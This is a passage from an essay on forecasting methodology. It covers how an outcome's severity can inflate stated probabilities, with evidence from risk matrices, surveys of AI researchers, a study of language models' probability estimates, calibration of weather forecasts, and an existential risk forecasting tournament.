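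People can also interpret the same question differently when its wording combines likelihood with other things. Wright and colleagues review a 1985 study in which Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein asked participants to rate the "risk of dying" from 30 activities and technologies, including smoking, surgery and nuclear power. The ratings of 15 experts correlated at 0.92 with the number of people each hazard killed in a year, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for three groups of non-experts. Wright and colleagues point out that the instructions left room for other features of a hazard, such as whether people choose to take the risk. The experts may have estimated deaths while the others rated something closer to how objectionable each hazard was. Many readers of the study concluded instead that the experts knew more.

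A 2002 study by Wright and others used more precise questions. Life insurance underwriters and students estimated how likely various potentially lethal events were and, separately, how likely a person was to die if one happened. Both groups ranked the events roughly correctly but overestimated the two quantities. The students' direct estimates were no worse than the underwriters'. Asking about lethality separately therefore did not prevent people from overestimating likelihood. But everyone answered both questions and all the events were potentially lethal, so the study can't show whether people would have overestimated more if the questions had not been separated.

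Many organisations separate likelihood from harm with a risk matrix, a grid on which staff rate each risk's likelihood along one side and its impact along the other. Checking whether the two ratings are unrelated is a poor test of this separation, because the true values may be related. A badly maintained chemical plant can have both more leaks and larger ones than a well-run plant. An inspector whose likelihood judgments were unaffected by severity would still rate the badly maintained plant higher on both likelihood and impact.

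Severity can inflate people's likelihood ratings even when those ratings fall as the harm rises. Suppose a small flood has a 20% chance, a medium one 5% and a large one 1%. If staff multiply the odds by severity weights of 1, 2 and 5, they'll state chances of 20%, 9.5% and 4.8%, overstating the odds of the large flood fivefold. Tony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that when frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

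Comparing people who rate the same risk avoids the problem of different true probabilities. But, as in Rigoli's surveys, a gloomy outlook could raise ratings of both likelihood and badness. Only an experiment that varies the harm, or varies whether people get the separate question, can show the effect of asking it.

### Asking language models before they see the payoffs

A language model can answer each question in a new conversation, so unlike a person, it doesn't remember the earlier questions. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, used this to compare beliefs with and without the payoffs shown. They took 200 cases from 20 public datasets, on subjects such as loan defaults, machine failures and breast tumours. For each case, they first gave the model only the evidence and asked for the probability of the event. They did this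 five times and averaged the answers.

Then, in a new conversation, they gave the model the same evidence and a decision to make. In one case, a student had failed all his courses. The penalty was 100 for offering him support he didn't need and 1,000 for failing to help before he dropped out. The model had to state the probability that he would drop out and choose whether to intervene. By Rudner's formula, it should intervene if that probability was above 100/1,100, or about 9%. Yamin and colleagues repeated each case with five pairs of penalties and eight ways of describing the decision.

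The tests used six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. When the models answered without first writing out their reasoning, adding the payoffs moved their stated probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points, beyond what random variation between answers would produce. Between a quarter and a half of their decisions also contradicted the probability they had just stated. Writing out the reasoning made the larger models' decisions much more consistent, but across the six models the probabilities still moved by 10 to 27 points.

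These large shifts aren't necessarily severity effects, because Yamin and colleagues measured the size of each change but not its direction. A model that lowered its probability when a miss became worse would score the same as one that raised it by the same amount. Their design could still test for a severity effect, because it presents the same case in two matched versions, one where a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm and one where the reverse is true. An analyst would only need to compare the average log-odds in the two versions.

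Yamin and colleagues also trained the models to repeat the probability they had given without payoffs and then choose the best action. When the trained models answered without written reasoning, the shift fell to between 2 and 12 points. This improvement changed little when the decision was described in new ways, but shifts were two to three times as large on subjects outside the training data. A model that had learned to keep stakes from affecting its forecasts of loan defaults would therefore need a separate check on questions about catastrophe. The models were trained to match their own earlier answers, so a model could score perfectly and still be wrong about the probability.

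In another test, Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence. The right response, as Jeffrey recommended to scientists, was to state a probability and say that the choice depends on the missing information. Without written reasoning or training, the models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11% to 43% of cases. Training raised this to at least 85%.

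### Wording questions about AI

The largest surveys of AI researchers combine likelihood and badness in some of their questions. In the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers about the long-run effects of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction given as an example of an extremely bad outcome. Smaller groups of respondents also answered more direct questions about extinction.

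| What the question asked about | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects, if such machines exist | 5% | 9% |
| AI causing extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | 5% | 16% |
| The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14% |
| The same at any time, caused by people's inability to control AI | 10% | 19% |

"Extremely bad" fails the clairvoyant test. Two researchers could expect exactly the same future and give different probabilities if only one of them counts a permanent dictatorship as extremely bad. The other questions also depend partly on values because they use the phrase "similarly severe".

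Of the three questions about extinction or disempowerment at any time or within 100 years, the last should have the lowest answer only if loss of control is a rare cause. But the outcome can't be more probable from loss of control than from AI in general, and yet the last question's median was twice as high. Severity can't explain this, because the outcome was equally bad in both wordings. Mentioning a loss of control may have helped people imagine how a disaster could happen. Different groups also answered the questions, and people like round numbers, so a small change in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. In log-odds the difference is 0.75, as much as a severity weight of 2 would add. An experiment that compares joined and separate questions must therefore describe the event in the same words in both, or an effect of wording may look like an effect of separation.

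A joined question about AI might be: "What is the chance that an AI system escapes human control before 2031, with extremely bad consequences?" An analyst could replace it with four questions:

1. What is the chance that, before 1 January 2031, an AI system runs for 30 consecutive days on computers whose owners have not authorised it, after copying itself there without human instruction?
2. If this happens, what is the chance that the system's actions cause at least $10 billion of damage within a year?
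3. How bad would that be, compared with a hurricane that caused the same amount of damage?
4. How high would the chance in question 1 have to be before you would want governments to halt the training of such systems for a year?

The first two questions ask for probabilities, and the third lets a respondent say that losing control of a machine is worse than the damage alone suggests. The fourth lets her recommend action without exaggerating the risk. If she would want a halt at a 2% chance, she can say so and still estimate the chance at 0.5%.

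Her answer to the fourth question also helps provide the independent measure of how bad each error would be that Weber's account lacks. Someone who would act only when the probability of danger exceeds t considers failing to act on a real danger (1 − t)/t times as bad as acting unnecessarily. A threshold of 2% implies a ratio of 49. If people with higher ratios also state higher probabilities for severe events, but not for equally likely mild ones, then their views of how bad each error would be are probably affecting their forecasts. Simply dividing each person's stated odds by her ratio would be a mistake, because someone with a ratio of 49 may still have reported her probability honestly.

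The order of the questions could matter. Before giving a probability, someone who wants to express alarm may need to know that she'll have a chance to do so. But if a detailed question about the damage came first, it could frighten her and raise the probability she believes. One solution is to tell respondents that they'll be able to rate the harm and recommend action, but ask about likelihood first. Researchers could add this version to the four-group test with matched pairs, and compare it with one that asks about harm first.

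## Correcting forecasts against questions that resolve

Most of the designs so far try to keep the harm of an outcome from affecting the forecaster's answer. An organisation could instead accept that some answers will be inflated, measure the inflation on questions that have already resolved, and remove it from forecasts that nobody can check yet.

Unlike payment or separate questions, correcting forecasts against past outcomes can work even if fear has changed what the forecaster believes. If the events she puts at 10% happen 3% of the time, an organisation can treat her next 10% as 3%, without knowing whether she is exaggerating on purpose, frightened or bad at arithmetic. But the organisation needs a record of events similar to the one it cares about, and no record includes an AI catastrophe.

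### A model of the inflation

A simple model has three unknown numbers, a, b and c:

log-odds of r = a + b × (log-odds of p) + c × s

Here s measures how much harm the event would do. The number a shifts every answer by the same amount, and c is the amount each unit of severity adds. If b is below 1, the forecaster stays too close to 50%, so she overstates rare events and understates common ones. In a matched pair with s equal to 1 for the severe outcome and 0 for the mild one, only the last term differs, so the gap between the answers is c and the severity weight w is e^c.

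Suppose s counts tenfold steps in damage above $1 million, so a $1 billion disaster has s = 3, and a forecaster's record gives a = 0.2, b = 0.8 and c = 0.3. She states a 10% probability for such a disaster, which is −2.2 in log-odds. Subtracting a (0.2) and cs (0.9), then dividing by b (0.8), gives corrected log-odds of −4.1, or about 1.6%. Without the severity term, the corrected probability would be 4.8%.

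The analyst can observe whether each event happened, but not p. A computer therefore tries many values of a, b and c, corrects all the past forecasts with each set, and keeps the set whose corrected forecasts have the best total score under the logarithmic rule. Statisticians call this logistic regression. It moves the forecaster's answers towards the frequency of events rather than towards her beliefs, so the estimate of c includes both fear that raised her belief and caution she added when reporting it.

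The record must include rare events that are mild and common events that are severe. Suppose severity has no effect on a forecaster's probabilities, but her b is 0.8. She will state 2.5% for events that happen 1% of the time, and 50% for events that happen half the time. If all the severe events in her record are rare and all the mild ones are common, an analyst who ignores b will attribute the overstatement to severity and calculate a severity weight of 2.5.

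Rare events also provide little information. When few events in a group happen, the uncertainty about the group's log-odds depends almost entirely on how many did. To have an 80% chance of detecting a c of 1 between a severe group and a mild one, the analyst needs about 16 events to happen in each group. If each event has a 1% chance, that requires about 1,600 resolved questions per group. A matched-pair experiment can detect a gap of the same size with about 126 people and no outcomes, if their answers vary as much as in the earlier example. It may therefore be more practical to estimate c from matched pairs and use resolved questions only for a and b.

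### Rain on The Weather Channel

Weather forecasts are good for testing the correction because they resolve every day. In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) checked about 169,000 forecasts that the American broadcaster made for 42 places between November 2004 and January 2006. The channel's same-day forecasts gave a 20% chance of rain 4,930 times, and it rained on 5.5% of those occasions. The stated odds were 20 to 80, or 0.25, and the observed odds were 5.5 to 94.5, or 0.058. Dividing the stated odds by the observed odds gives a severity weight of 4.3, if severity explains the whole difference.

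There is some reason to think that the consequences of an error can bias a forecast. Curry (2012), in *The Weatherman Is Not a Moron*, quotes an article by the statistician Nate Silver, who explains that viewers don't mind a nice day after a forecast of rain, but curse the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the Weather Channel, told Silver that an unbiased forecast would cause trouble.

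A constant weight of 4.3 would mean that it rained after only 13% of the 40% forecasts, but Bickel and Kim found that same-day forecasts from 40% to 90% were well calibrated. A later table, *What's the chance of rain*, shows a similar pattern in the channel's next-day forecasts for the southern United States from April to September. The last column gives the stated odds divided by the observed odds.

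| Stated chance of rain | How often it rained | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 2.7 |
| 20% | 11% | 2.0 |
| 30% | 26% | 1.2 |
| 40% | 45% | 0.8 |
| 50% | 53% | 0.9 |
| 60% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 70% | 76% | 0.7 |
| 80% | 80% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 93% | 0.7 |

A straight line in log-odds, fitted to these nine rows with equal weights, has a slope b of about 0.76 and an intercept a of about 0.05. The line comes within eight percentage points of every stated figure. The channel also understated most of the high chances, so its overstatement of low ones looks mostly like a general pull towards the middle.

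Bickel and Kim suggest that the cause was the channel's editing procedure, which had nothing to do with picnics. Forecasters changed a description such as "partly cloudy" rather than the probabilities themselves, and software then made the smallest adjustment to the underlying numbers that fitted the new description. Any chance of rain up to 29% counted as dry, so the software may have treated all dry forecasts as nearly equivalent. Bickel and Kim learned about this procedure from Rose, who also told Silver about the trouble with unbiased forecasts.

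The drop in the weight near 30% fits the software explanation well, but it doesn't rule out caution. A viewer who hears 40% may already take an umbrella, so the channel would have a reason to exaggerate only the low chances that might leave her unprepared.

If concern about ruined picnics caused the bias, it should be worse in summer. In Bickel and Kim's data, next-day forecasts overstated the chance of rain by an average of 6.4 percentage points in the warm half of the year and 1.4 points in the cool half. But *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011), which covered 734 weather stations from 2008 to 2010, found the reverse, with an overstatement of 0.6 points in the warm months and 3.2 points in the cool months.

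Bickel and colleagues also found that the National Weather Service, the government forecaster, understated the chance of next-day rain by 1.7 percentage points in the cool months and 3.0 in the warm ones. This suggests that the bias comes from the forecaster rather than from rain itself, although part of the difference comes from how the service publishes its forecasts. Its website didn't display chances of 0% and rarely displayed 10%, so they recorded a missing figure as 0%.

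A viewer can use the table to correct a forecast without settling any of this. If the channel forecasts a 20% chance of rain tomorrow, she can plan for 11%. But she can't estimate c from the table, because it doesn't separate days when rain would do a lot of harm from days when it would do little. An analyst could estimate c by comparing forecasts for public holidays with forecasts for ordinary weekdays.

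### Cooke's method

An analyst can give more weight to experts who have done well on other questions, instead of correcting each expert's answers. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method for doing this. For each quantity, an expert gives a median, a low value that she thinks has a 5% chance of being too high, and a high value that she thinks has a 5% chance of being too low. Some of the questions are "seed" questions, whose answers the analyst knows but the expert doesn't.

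With 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should expect one true value below her low figure, nine between that and her median, nine between her median and her high figure, and one above it. Suppose Ada's counts are 1, 10, 8 and 1, while Ben, who tends to overstate, has 6, 11, 3 and 0. The analyst calculates how often a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, which is about 97% for Ada and 0.02% for Ben. The analyst then multiplies each expert's score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, and may exclude anyone below a cutoff. The results are used as weights in an average of the experts' forecasts.

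The method would nearly eliminate Ben's influence, which is useful if he also overstates the danger the analyst is asking about. But it doesn't change Ada's answers. If every expert inflates the probability of a catastrophe, any weighted average of their answers is inflated too. For example, if two experts both believe 1% but state 5% and 9%, no set of weights can bring the average below 5%.

Seed questions can also miss the severity effect completely. An expert might estimate the flow of a river accurately and still exaggerate the chance of a deadly flood. If some seed questions were about harmful outcomes, the analyst could estimate each expert's c by comparing the expert's errors on harmful and harmless outcomes. The analyst could then subtract c from the expert's answer rather than just reducing her weight.

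### Extending the correction to catastrophe

A c estimated on ordinary events applies to an AI catastrophe only if the effect of severity keeps growing at the same rate far beyond the harms in the record. Suppose c is 0.3 for each tenfold increase in deaths, and the record runs from 1 death to 10,000. Human extinction is almost six more tenfold increases. The correction turns a stated 3% into 0.16% if the effect keeps growing, but into 0.9% if it stops growing at 10,000 deaths.

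Sampling error also grows with the extrapolation. If the 95% confidence interval for c runs from 0.1 to 0.5, the corrected figure could be anywhere from 1.1% to 0.02%, even if the straight line is right.

The correction also requires that severity affect a forecaster's answers in the same way when nobody will check them. Wright and colleagues argue that experts judge probabilities well only if the subject lets them learn from outcomes. Weather forecasters get detailed feedback and have a reason to use it. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week but were no better calibrated than anyone else about particular hands, apparently because they had no reason to pay attention. For events in the far future, Wright and colleagues think an analyst can only make sure that an expert's probabilities are consistent with one another. A forecaster who has learned not to exaggerate next month's risks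 may still exaggerate the risks in 2100.

Successful warnings can also distort the estimate of c. Wright and colleagues describe a waiter who gives poor service to customers he expects to tip badly, and so never learns how they would have tipped after good service. Something similar happens when a government acts on a forecast. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives severe and mild events a 10% chance each, and the government then halves the risk of the severe ones. The severe events will happen 5% of the time, and the estimated severity weight will be 2.1, although she never exaggerated. Making questions conditional on what the government does would avoid this, but a question can then resolve only if its condition is met.

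### Short-range and long-range forecasts of AI

The 2022 existential risk tournament gives some evidence about whether errors on short-range questions carry over to long-range ones. The strongest proponents of AI risk gave especially extreme forecasts only on long-range questions, so an analyst who fitted the model to their short-range answers might find nothing to correct.

A correction based on those answers would then remove too little of the exaggeration, whether the proponents exaggerated because feedback would take a long time to arrive, as Karger and colleagues think, or because the distant outcomes were so severe.

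But the proponents could also have held consistent beliefs that look extreme only over long periods. Suppose one person thinks a measure of AI capability doubles every year and another thinks it doubles every two years. Their predictions differ by a factor of two after two years and by a factor of about 1,000 after twenty. Someone who expects faster growth can therefore give ordinary answers about 2024 and alarming ones about 2100 without any bias. A correction that pulled the later answers towards everyone else's would remove a real disagreement.

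The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 of the tournament's early questions, all resolved by mid-2025, and finds that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, also from the institute, reports that the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. Experts and superforecasters both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend.

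On AI progress, both groups made the opposite mistake from the one a severity correction is meant to remove. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened. The first three rows are standard tests of AI models, covering competition mathematics, exam questions in many subjects, and questions about long texts.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
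| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Experts came closer to the truth here, but they did worse on some climate technology questions. Superforecasters predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts predicted 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. In both fields, the experts expected more change than the superforecasters did. They may have been enthusiastic about their own subjects, which would raise their forecasts of both good and bad developments.

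None of this measures c, because doing well on a mathematics test harms nobody. It doesn't give a reliable value for a either, because all four AI results went the same way, probably for the same underlying reason, and so provide little more evidence than one surprise would.

Correcting for severity alone can make a forecast less accurate. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that very powerful AI arrives by a certain date, and a 15% chance of catastrophe if it does, for a total of 3%. If the right figures are 60% and 5%, the total is still 3%. An analyst who corrected only her overestimate of the danger would get 1%, and one who corrected only her underestimate of progress would get 9%.

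The institute found that accuracy on the 38 short-run questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about any of the long-run risks, so an organisation cannot rely on the most accurate participants for an agreed view of those risks. Many of the 38 questions had little to do with how dangerous AI would be, so a forecaster who understood that danger well might have gained no advantage on them.

### Choosing questions that bear on a distant risk

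Conditional trees are a method of finding near-term questions whose answers would change people's minds about a distant one. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as reducing the population below 5,000. They also named events with at least a 10% chance of happening that would change their estimate considerably. The researchers turned these events into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would consider extinction if it did or didn't happen.

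A simple way to rank the questions is by how far the answer should move a forecaster on average. Suppose she gives extinction a 1% chance, thinks an event has a 20% chance, and would move to 3% if it happened. To be consistent, she must move to 0.5% if it doesn't, because

0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 1%

Her average move is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.8 percentage points. An event that would move her forecast to 50% but has only a 0.1% chance of happening gives an average move of about 0.1 points. A question that could change her forecast dramatically can therefore be less useful than one that could change it only modestly.

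McCaslin and colleagues used a more elaborate measure with the same purpose and found that their questions resolving by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. One of the highest-ranked questions was whether, by 2030, AI systems will do something such as preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The ranking is tentative because only eight people made the ratings. The interviews also took a lot of work.

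These answers can show whether a forecaster's long-range number depends on evidence. If she said an event's failure to happen would move her from 1% to 0.5%, but she stays at 1% when it doesn't happen, something other than evidence may be keeping her number up. Checking her figures for consistency in advance is less useful. If she multiplied all her odds of extinction by ten, her answers would be 9.2% overall, 23.6% if the event happens and 4.8% if it doesn't. The last two imply an overall figure of 8.6%, close enough to 9.2% that an analyst would probably not notice the difference.

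An organisation could also estimate c with a series of questions about AI incidents. Each would ask whether a named developer will disclose, within the next three months, that one of its AI systems accessed outside computers without authorisation. One version would count any such incident, and the others would count only incidents that did at least $1 million, $100 million or $10 billion of damage. More harmful incidents should also be rarer, so to separate c from b, the analyst would need to pair each version with a question about a harmless event that is about as rare, such as an unusually long breakdown of the developer's website.

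Researchers could use incidents that developers disclosed in 2026 to check forecasts made before the disclosures. They shouldn't collect new forecasts about these incidents, because people who know that something happened tend to think they would have expected it.

The questions should explicitly cover disclosure, since a developer can hide a small incident more easily than a large one. If forecasters predicted incidents but half of the mild ones stayed secret, their forecasts for mild incidents would look too high by about 0.7 in log-odds, and the estimate of c would be too low by the same amount.

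With ten developers and four quarters, each version of the question would resolve 40 times a year. If a tenth of the questions about $1 million incidents resolved positively, the analyst would need four years to collect the required 16 events. With luck, the $10 billion version would never resolve positively, so the analyst would still have to extrapolate to the most severe incidents.

### Can a track record expose exaggeration?

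In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's tendency to overstate rare dangers is "simply empirically undetectable" from any realistic track record. They compare two hypothetical forecasters who know every event's true probability. One reports it exactly, and the other does the same but never reports less than 1%. They calculate that a 95% chance of telling the two apart would require about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule and about a trillion under the Brier rule.

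Their calculation assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1%. On those questions, the floor worsens the second forecaster's score by an average of 0.0025 points under the logarithmic rule, or 0.000025 points averaged over all questions. Luck changes a single score by about 0.5 points, 20,000 times that overall average.

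Narayanan and Kapoor give only orders of magnitude. Filling in the details raises their figures to about two billion and two trillion forecasts from each person, so under their assumptions the conclusion is, if anything, understated. But the conclusion changes completely if both people answer the same questions, because both lose points when an unlikely event happens, and most of the luck cancels out.

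| Conditions | Logarithmic rule | Brier rule |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, all probabilities equally common | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same questions, all probabilities equally common | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| Same questions, all true probabilities below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

A tournament can easily give everyone the same questions. Writing 1,000 questions about rare events is harder, but an organisation can do it by repeating one question for many companies, countries and months.

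An analyst can use even fewer questions if the exaggeration is large. Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is a forecaster who says 1% when the truth is one in a million. If she gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events, her forecasts imply only about a 5% chance (0.99 to the power 300) that none of them happens, so seeing none happen is reasonable evidence of exaggeration. Ruling out a probability of one in 10,000 in the same way would take about 30,000 events. Pooling can therefore detect a forecaster who never goes below 1% much more easily than it can distinguish one in 10,000 from one in a million.

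Pooling works less well when the events are related. A single discovery about AI security could cause incidents at several companies or prevent them all. If the outcomes have an average correlation of just 0.01, 300 questions provide about as much information as 75 independent ones, and even a million provide no more than 100 would. Spreading the questions over different years and kinds of risk would reduce the correlation, but would also make them less like the AI questions the organisation cares about.

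Correcting a forecast using a forecaster's record assumes that the new question resembles the resolved ones, which is a serious problem for forecasts of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a good record of predicting elections would not make anyone credible about aliens landing, and they think extinction from AI is just as unlike the events in any forecaster's record. They accept that success in predicting AI milestones is evidence of skill at predicting more of them. Forecasts of increasingly large incidents could therefore support a correction for the next, somewhat larger incident, but they would give much weaker support to a correction for extinction.

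A forecaster who is unsure of a small probability and wants the best expected score should report her average estimate, not the high end of her range as Narayanan and Kapoor claim. They favor the high end because the logarithmic rule penalizes understatement so heavily. But suppose she thinks the probability is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%. Her chance of seeing the event is the average of the three, 0.37%, and a proper scoring rule gives her the highest expected score for reporting that. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a note that the rule rewards the mean, but suggest that the median might better represent what she believes.

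The mean here, 0.37%, is nearly four times the median of 0.1%, so they are right that wide uncertainty produces higher reports. But if her uncertainty is justified, 0.37% of such events will happen, so the higher figure isn't an exaggeration. Someone equally uncertain about a harmless event should also report 0.37%, so this kind of uncertainty creates no gap between reports for the severe and mild events in a matched pair.
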